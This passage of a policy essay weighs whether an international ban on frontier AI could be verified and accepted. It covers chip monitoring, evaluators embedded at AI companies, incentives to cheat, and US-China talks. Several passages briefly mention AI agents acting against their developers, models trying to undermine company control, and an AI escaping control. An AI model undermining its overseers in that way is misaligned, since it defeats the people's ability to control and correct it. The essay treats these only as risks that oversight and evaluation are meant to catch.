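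The comparison with nuclear weapons has itself become a field of study. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Critics of the comparison make five main objections:

- AI has uses throughout the economy, while nuclear weapons are a narrow military technology.
- Software is intangible and hard to detect.
- AI changes faster than governments can negotiate.
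- Private companies lead its development, whereas governments built the bomb.
- People do not agree on the danger as they did after Hiroshima.

Hatz answers that the nuclear analogy can be useful even where the two technologies differ. In this view, it supplies concepts such as deterrence, helps identify policies that are likely to fail, and makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss, because governments once seriously considered putting all dangerous nuclear work under international control. These are fair reasons to study nuclear history, but they don't show that anyone could monitor an AI treaty.

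In a 2023 work covered by the review, Mauricio Baker, who later led the study of verification described above, argued that checking an AI treaty could become about as manageable as checking nuclear ones if inspectors concentrated on chips instead of software and governments developed the methods in advance. Sastry and colleagues also favour controlling chips, but they point out that chips are harder to detect than uranium because they are not radioactive. They add that anyone who obtains a trained model can copy it, which is impossible with uranium. Monitoring chips could therefore reveal that someone was making a dangerous model, but it would do much less to stop the finished model from spreading.

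Fujimoto and Benz raise a more basic objection. Nuclear inspectors rely on physical measurements that any trained expert can check. For example, the Soviet SS-20 missile, which the 1987 treaty banned, looked the same from outside as the permitted SS-25, but inspectors could tell them apart by measuring neutrons. No comparable instrument can yet show that an AI model is dangerous. This objection is strong against a rule about how safe a model must be, but much weaker against a limit on how many chips may work together.

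But the number of chips is only a rough guide to the danger. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that a treaty could fail even if everyone verifiably stayed within its limit, because the limit could be wrong.

Engineers might also be able to make permitted uses easier to distinguish from forbidden ones. Scher and Thiergart suggest connecting chips in groups of, for example, 128, with fast links inside each group and slow links to the outside. Such a group could still run a model that answers users' questions in text, but it could not be used efficiently in a large training run. Inspectors could check the connections without reading any code, which would protect secrets, as the sensors at missile factories did.

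Safety precautions leave no physical trace that outsiders can detect, so someone has to inspect a company's internal records. The trade-off between transparency and security would be easier to manage if both sides trusted a third party to inspect those records and publish only its conclusions.

### Anthropic and OpenAI admit outside evaluators

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that every leading AI company give outside evaluators lasting access similar to an employee's. He called this "the key step for verifiability of any pacing commitments", meaning promises to slow down. That autumn, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised "employee-like access".

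In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving such access to METR, a nonprofit that assesses advanced AI models. It said it could not publish everything relevant to safety, because some of that information would help malicious people and some, such as information about computing and training, was commercially sensitive.

Anthropic gave six METR staff company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as its own risk teams have, according to Dmytro Syzov's report for the Ukrainian site InternetUA (2026). Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes, but it can demand the removal of material in a few categories fixed in advance, such as customer data and details of how its models are built. METR can say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified.

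METR published its first major findings from inside Anthropic on 5 November, on whether AI was speeding up the company's research. It had begun the work in August, before the new terms, and Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises the results. Over 11 weeks, METR studied internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed 80 percent of the current speed-up to help from AI.

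In August, Anthropic told the public that AI had less than doubled the speed of its research. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the company conceded in a confidential version of that report, which METR could read, that the true figure might be above 2. No satellite could have discovered this. METR also disagreed with the company on a point that matters for any future rule. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but thought it plausible that these models had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold for automated research.

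According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed from the published report most of the evidence for the speed-up that the evaluators had found most informative, because it could have helped other developers move faster. METR was allowed to disclose this, and it listed what it could and could not discuss. Readers can therefore see how much they have to take on METR's word, but they can't check the conclusion.

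The trade-off seems to depend on the subject. Earlier in the year, METR had assessed Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, on the risk that AI agents used inside the companies might act against their developers' wishes. That time, the companies removed nothing important to the conclusions, apart from exceptions noted in the report. Companies may find it easier to reveal their models' misbehaviour than the methods that make their research faster.

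Even with inside access, METR could not measure the speed-up precisely. Its estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how it analysed the tests, and its estimate was 1.4 when it included models from other companies. A treaty that banned companies from using AI to double their pace would be very hard to enforce with estimates this imprecise.

OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which the company published on 16 November, names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as the assessors. METR will look for misbehaviour in a single large training run. Goodfire will study the inner workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's researchers. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks on site reviewing OpenAI's own tests for problems such as deception.

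Apollo Research has a team of six inside OpenAI for four months to investigate whether models try to undermine the company's control over them. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that the right to publicly explain the limits of this work is an essential part of the agreement. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) quotes some of the terms. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may publish what it learns from conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

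Critics said this fell well short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told NPR in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees. None could read the company's internal messages. Apollo's team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who approaches them, unless OpenAI has approved that employee in advance. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors. By early December, Nightingale's researchers had warned that the limits might prevent Apollo from reaching a definite finding, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot*.

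Access to employees is especially important for detecting skipped precautions, because a company's records may not mention work that nobody did. OpenAI's rules protect the company from rumours and misquotation, but they also make it harder for staff to report skipped precautions quietly.

Anthropic compares its arrangement to bank supervision, in which government examiners work inside the largest banks. But bank examiners have legal powers, whereas METR is there at Anthropic's invitation. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has too few staff, that some of them have close social ties to AI companies (which METR had itself disclosed), and that Anthropic can withdraw METR's access at any time. These are good reasons not to treat METR as a regulator, though its disagreement with Anthropic about the warning threshold shows that it does not simply repeat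 what the company says.

These arrangements are a much easier test than a treaty would be. Both companies invited the evaluators and set the terms. In a treaty between rival states, both governments would have to trust the evaluators, and an American nonprofit would probably not satisfy China. The companies were worried about competitors, whereas a government would also worry about military secrets.

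### When dangerous models need fewer chips

Nearly all the hardware proposals assume that dangerous models need a lot of computing power. Scher and Thiergart list progress in algorithms and methods for training a model across separate data centers among the core difficulties of verification. So far, the most advanced models have remained conspicuous because developers have used more and more computing power on them. According to Ansari, the amount has doubled about every six months.

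A ban on the largest runs would stop that growth, but researchers could still find better algorithms. Suppose a dangerous model now needs 10,000 chips for 100 days, and better algorithms halve the number of chips needed every year. Within three and a half years, the same model would need fewer than 1,000 chips, which is below the scale that Baker and colleagues' plan covers. If AI is speeding up research, as METR thinks it is at Anthropic, this might happen sooner.

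Governments could respond by lowering the limit, but they would then have to inspect many more data centers, including those of universities and ordinary businesses. Inspections would become more intrusive as training runs became harder to detect. In the example, the model would need only about 220 chips by mid-2032, the earliest that built-in meters could be in wide use. Detecting a run of that size would be much more like finding a hidden laboratory than detecting a nuclear test.

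## Would reckless AI developers and their governments accept a ban?

Governments would have to agree on an AI ban before anyone could monitor it. The governments of the leading developers have reasons to refuse, and some of the actors that most need restraining would see no benefit to themselves in a ban.

### Whom a treaty can bind

A government that fears falling behind may take the danger of AI seriously and still think that coming second would be worse. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* quotes President Trump's slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and cites a US government commission that in 2024 recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire artificial general intelligence. According to the paper, China does not yet appear determined to race. A treaty binds governments directly once they join. A frightened government also has a reason to join, because a ban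 would stop its rival's progress too, which is what it fears most.

A company may accept a risk because most of the harm would fall on other people. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion takes a 1 percent chance of causing $50 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $500 billion, but the shareholders can't lose more than the company is worth, so their expected loss is $10 billion. This reasoning assumes that courts and stock markets survive the disaster. If AI killed everyone, the shareholders would die too. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) admits that a commercial "race to the bottom" can make AI more dangerous, and calls building it too fast "reckless".

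Treaties bind states, so an AI ban would apply to companies only through national law. The Partial Test Ban Treaty obliges each member to prevent nuclear explosions anywhere under its jurisdiction, but no private company had nuclear weapons to test. The treaty therefore offers no evidence on whether a government would enforce a ban against one of its most valuable industries.

National law applies even to a fully reckless owner, one who would risk the end of the world for growth. A fine is unlikely to deter such a person, though prison or losing the company might. But the owner could move the work to a country outside the treaty.

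A treaty cannot bind an AI system. A system that did not care whether people survived, like the unaligned AI in Christiano's argument, would lose nothing it valued in the catastrophe people fear. Governments could only stop people from building such a system or keep it away from the computers it needs.

### What governments would give up

The superpowers lost little by giving up atmospheric nuclear tests and biological weapons, but AI is central to both economic growth and defence. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (Dasdan, 2026) compares advanced AI with past arms control on eight dimensions.

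| Dimension | Chemical and biological weapons | Nuclear weapons | Advanced AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic value | Limited, mainly military | High, military | Extreme, military and economic |
| Overlap of military and economic motives | Small, despite a large civilian industry | Small, despite civilian nuclear power | Almost complete |
| Separating military from civilian work | Partly possible | Partly possible | Not possible |
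| Verification | Inspections for chemical weapons, none for biological | Inspectors can track materials | Software is hard to observe, large-scale computing partly observable |
| Effect on reputation | Strong taboo | Both stigma and prestige | Prestige |
| Substitutes | Conventional weapons | Partial | None |
| Barriers to entry | Moderate | Very high | High for the best models, lower for copying them |
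| Time available | Decades | Decades | Possibly much less |

Dasdan considers the third row the most important, because a country that restricted military AI would also have to restrict much of its economy. The grades are Dasdan's own judgement, and the last one is a conjecture.

The comparison also relies on treaties covering whole classes of weapons, whereas the test ban left nuclear arsenals alone and restricted only one way of testing. An AI treaty could be similarly narrow. Finke (2026) points out in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* that a cap on the computing power used in training would not stop AI development, because better data and algorithms would keep improving the models. A government could accept the cap and still have better AI every year. This would make the cap easier to accept but less effective, as allowing underground testing did for the 1963 treaty. Dasdan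 is right that AI has no substitute if countries must give it up altogether, but a country that gave up only the largest training runs could use better data and algorithms instead.

The danger from AI is harder to demonstrate than the danger from nuclear tests was. By 1963, scientists had been measuring fallout in milk and bones for years. No one can measure an AI catastrophe before it happens, and the worst disasters might come without a smaller one first. Experts also disagree about how likely such disasters are. *Why I think a global AI pause almost certainly won't happen*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, cites the split among the three researchers often called the godfathers of AI. Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton think superintelligence is fairly close and could be catastrophic, while Yann LeCun rejects both claims.

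Finke assumes that governments willing to negotiate would already consider AI about as dangerous as nuclear war seemed in the 1960s. Kennedy reportedly thought the Cuban missile crisis had at least a one in three chance of ending in nuclear war. Few leaders have said they consider AI nearly that dangerous, and until they do, the comparison with the 1963 test ban is weak.

A government that expected to win the race might prefer to keep racing even if it believed the warnings. Dasdan gives three reasons why it should accept mutual restraint instead: an AI that escaped control would harm the winner too, nobody can be sure of winning, and rivals may steal or copy whatever the winner builds. These are good reasons for a government that takes the risk of catastrophe into account. Dasdan admits that the assumption that governments and companies do so is "more tenuous", and a purely reckless actor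 by definition does not.

War makes restraint even less likely. Dasdan reports that Ukraine produced about 2.2 million drones in 2024, and analysts expected more than 4.5 million in 2025, despite years of international talks about governing such weapons. This shows how little governments care about limits when they are fighting for survival. It doesn't show whether an agreement to limit drones would have held, because Russia and Ukraine didn't have one.

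### When a ban would help a secret cheat

A ban could make things worse if cautious actors complied and a reckless one secretly cheated. This risk depends partly on how much the ban covers. A ban on reckless gambles alone would not change what cautious actors do, since they avoid such gambles anyway, so it would not help a cheater pull further ahead.

Inspectors can count large training runs much more easily than they can tell which ones are reckless, so an enforceable ban would probably stop the careful runs too. Suppose a careful developer gains 4 units a year from its training runs and a reckless one gains 10. Without a ban, the reckless developer pulls ahead by 6 units a year. If a ban prohibits all large runs and the reckless developer secretly continues at full speed, it pulls ahead by 10 units a year, so the ban increases the advantage of being reckless.

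Hiding a project also slows it down, because the developer can't openly buy chips, recruit widely or sell its best model. If secrecy reduces its gain below 6, its lead grows more slowly than it would have without a ban, even if nobody catches it. In this example, the objection succeeds only if a hidden project can keep more than 60 percent of its open pace. Nobody has measured how much of that pace a hidden project can keep, and better algorithms would raise the share by reducing the number of chips to hide.

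A state is also more tempted to cheat when it has more to gain. With the earlier numbers for Coe and Vaynman's model, a state that would gain 6 units from a secret weapon complied as long as its rival detected at least 19 percent of unsuccessful attempts. If the state would gain 18 units and nothing else changed, the rival would have to detect 86 percent. A state with little to gain from cheating might comply even if nobody could detect defection, so the LessWrong essay goes too far in calling a pause "meaningless" in that case. But few people think a government would gain little from more advanced AI.

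The Soviet biological weapons programme is a poor guide to what a secret AI project could achieve. Its secret weapons brought the Soviet Union little, but an AI system could be useful even if no outsider knew it existed. For instance, it could speed up weapons research or find weaknesses in a rival's computer networks.

Analysts disagree about whether such a lead would be decisive. Some cited in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* worry that advanced AI could find a rival's submarines and mobile missile launchers, or make missile defence impenetrable, so that the rival could no longer deter an attack. The political scientist James Fearon replies that such efforts could be defeated by countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome. Others expect spies to erase any lead quickly. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) asks how a slightly better model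 would lead to military domination when factories, energy, alliances and logistics also matter.

These doubts are convincing for a lead of a few months, but less so if AI systems begin to improve themselves so quickly that such a lead becomes very large. Either way, a government deciding whether to cheat would act on what it believed it could gain, even if it was wrong.

A ban could still be safer than no ban even if one developer secretly broke it. Suppose five developers are racing and each has a 1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe every year, for a combined chance of about 4.9 percent. If four stop and the fifth continues in secret, the chance falls to 1 percent, although the fifth pulls ahead. The ban would increase the danger only if secrecy made the remaining project about five times as risky. That is possible, because a secret project has no outside evaluators and little chance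 to learn from other people's mistakes.

### Keeping chips away from cheats and holdouts

A shortage of chips would hold back reckless developers as well as cautious ones, whereas a penalty deters only those who care about it. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Compute Pause Button". Governments would restrict exports of advanced chips, limit how many are made, license buyers and keep a registry of where the chips go.

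Such controls have been compared to income tax that an employer withholds before paying wages. A government that waited to punish violators would be like a tax office collecting from people who had already spent the money. Prevention matters more for AI than for tax, since a fine would be useless after an irreversible catastrophe.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher et al., 2025) is a draft treaty whose members would promise not to develop artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, "by any means". Only members could own or operate chips that, if unsupervised, might lead to superintelligence. A country that refused to join would therefore lose access to those chips. France and China faced no such penalty for staying out of the test ban, because they could make their own bombs.

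Members would also have to help, or at least not obstruct, "reasonable measures" to prevent such development in countries outside the treaty. The test ban only forbade its members to help others test. That weaker rule was enough, because the ban kept most of its benefit even though France and China went on testing. The researchers argue that even one failure would defeat a ban on superintelligence. Much would depend on which measures counted as reasonable. Sanctions might work against a small country, but no coalition could safely use force against a nuclear power.

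Scher cites the treaties on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and on ozone-destroying chemicals as partial precedents. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk about the draft treaty, he says that governments have done similar things before "to some extent", but warns against concluding that such a treaty would be normal.

Chip controls would work best if every country that can make chips joined. If China stayed out, restrictions might encourage it to build its own supply. Asia Times reported in July 2026 that Chinese commentators widely expected that further American curbs would make Chinese firms more self-sufficient. The United States already restricts chip exports partly to keep its lead, which makes it harder to persuade China that similar controls under a treaty would protect everyone rather than preserve that lead.

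According to Finke, if members of an agreement could not switch off each other's data centers, the great powers would comply mainly to protect their reputations. The value of a good reputation would depend on whether countries with advanced AI still gained from trading with the rest of the world, which Finke thinks is uncertain. Smaller countries would be easier to influence. If the NATO countries and China had joined, they could pressure almost any other country.

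### Conditions for relaxing or ending a ban

Governments may be readier to accept a ban if they know when it will end. Finke examined eight sets of past agreements, including the Biological Weapons Convention, and found that none specified what would cause the whole treaty to lapse. Most dealt only with members that wanted to leave early. The omission did little harm to the test ban, because nobody was waiting for atmospheric tests to become safe. But most governments want the benefits of AI, and a ban with no stated end would require them to give up some of those benefits indefinitely.

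Finke assumes a cap on training computation that members would raise in steps, and judges possible conditions for raising it by four standards. A good condition would reflect the true danger, leave governments enough control over their own affairs, be easy to verify and have worked in earlier treaties. These standards conflict. For example, a fixed end date is easy to verify, but the danger might be just as great on that date, and companies could spend the years before it preparing for a rush.

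A council of experts could judge the danger more directly. The draft treaty would require an "established consensus about the efficacy of ASI-alignment methods", meaning agreement that researchers know how to make superintelligence pursue the goals its makers intend. But governments might reject the council's judgement, and companies would have a strong incentive to meet the wording of any condition without making their systems safer.

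Finke recommends setting up a new organisation at the start, which would specify conditions for raising the cap after a fixed period. Members could withdraw in extraordinary circumstances, as they can from the test ban. Setting the conditions later would postpone the hardest decision until researchers knew more, but governments would join without knowing what conditions they would have to meet.

Finke suggests four months' notice for withdrawal, one month more than the test ban requires. The figure is based on how long a country outside the agreement would need to build a data center if it acquired enough chips to catch up. The fastest such construction so far took about four months, so members would have time to leave and stay ahead.

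A right to withdraw would also limit what a country could gain by cheating secretly, provided others discovered the cheating in time. Finke takes American models to be about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. If the United States stopped and China secretly continued at full speed, China would catch up in seven months. If withdrawal required four months' notice, the United States would have to discover the violation within three months to withdraw before China caught up, or within ten if secrecy halved China's pace. If the United States cheated instead, China would fall further behind, so China would need at least as much confidence in the monitoring.

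### Talks between the United States and China

In September 2026, Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, agreed in Washington to set up a communication channel for AI incidents (The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel*, 2026). They also agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which the White House said would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reported that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, though analysts thought the new working groups could help prevent disputes from escalating.

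Trump and Xi agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI when they met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The United States had tightened restrictions on advanced chip exports to China just before the meeting. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reported that Trump warned regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to remain under human control.

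The most specific commitment became public the next day, when the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Udinmwen points out that neither government has explained how this would work (*Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

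Such a rule restricts how armies use AI, but not what companies train. Both governments would probably give up little by accepting it, since few generals want to hand over their authority to AI. It would also be very hard to verify, because an outsider watching a missile launch can't tell whether a person or a computer chose the target. In both respects it resembles the Biological Weapons Convention more than the test ban.

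### Anthropic's six-week delay

One company has slowed down without waiting for a treaty. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January. Pretraining is the first and usually largest stage of training. The delay was mainly meant to improve the model's alignment and protect it from theft. According to the passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), no incident prompted the delay. Amodei thinks extra time is valuable if developers use it well, because they can influence how AI turns out rather than just rolling "grim cosmic dice" with fixed odds.

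Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The delay may have much less effect on the world, because it applies only to Anthropic. In Gan's model, too, one laboratory that slows down alone improves safety much less than a rule that binds every laboratory.

The delay may also hurt Anthropic less than it seems. The company's shares rose about 8 percent in early trading after the announcement, according to the newsletter *AI* (Parekh, 2026). One morning's trading proves little, but investors evidently did not think the company had given up its position. Nixon's renunciation of germ weapons also did little harm to the United States, even though it was permanent and Amodei's delay is not.

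Amodei also wants the law to require a waiting period before any company uses a new frontier model to help build the next one. He proposes 60 to 90 days for everyone, while Anthropic has so far committed to 14, as Parekh notes. The difference is roughly what one would expect from a company that wants restraint but fears its competitors. The superpowers were in a similar position in 1963, when each was willing to stop atmospheric tests permanently only if the other did too.

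Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects to letting AI companies regulate themselves, and points out that Anthropic was winning the race when it called for a slowdown. A leader can slow down more easily than its rivals, and a shared limit on the pace of development could protect its lead. Even so, Karpf reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX responded favourably to Amodei's September proposal. Their support commits them to nothing until a government proposes a law with inspections and penalties, but a purely reckless developer would have had no reason to offer it except for show.
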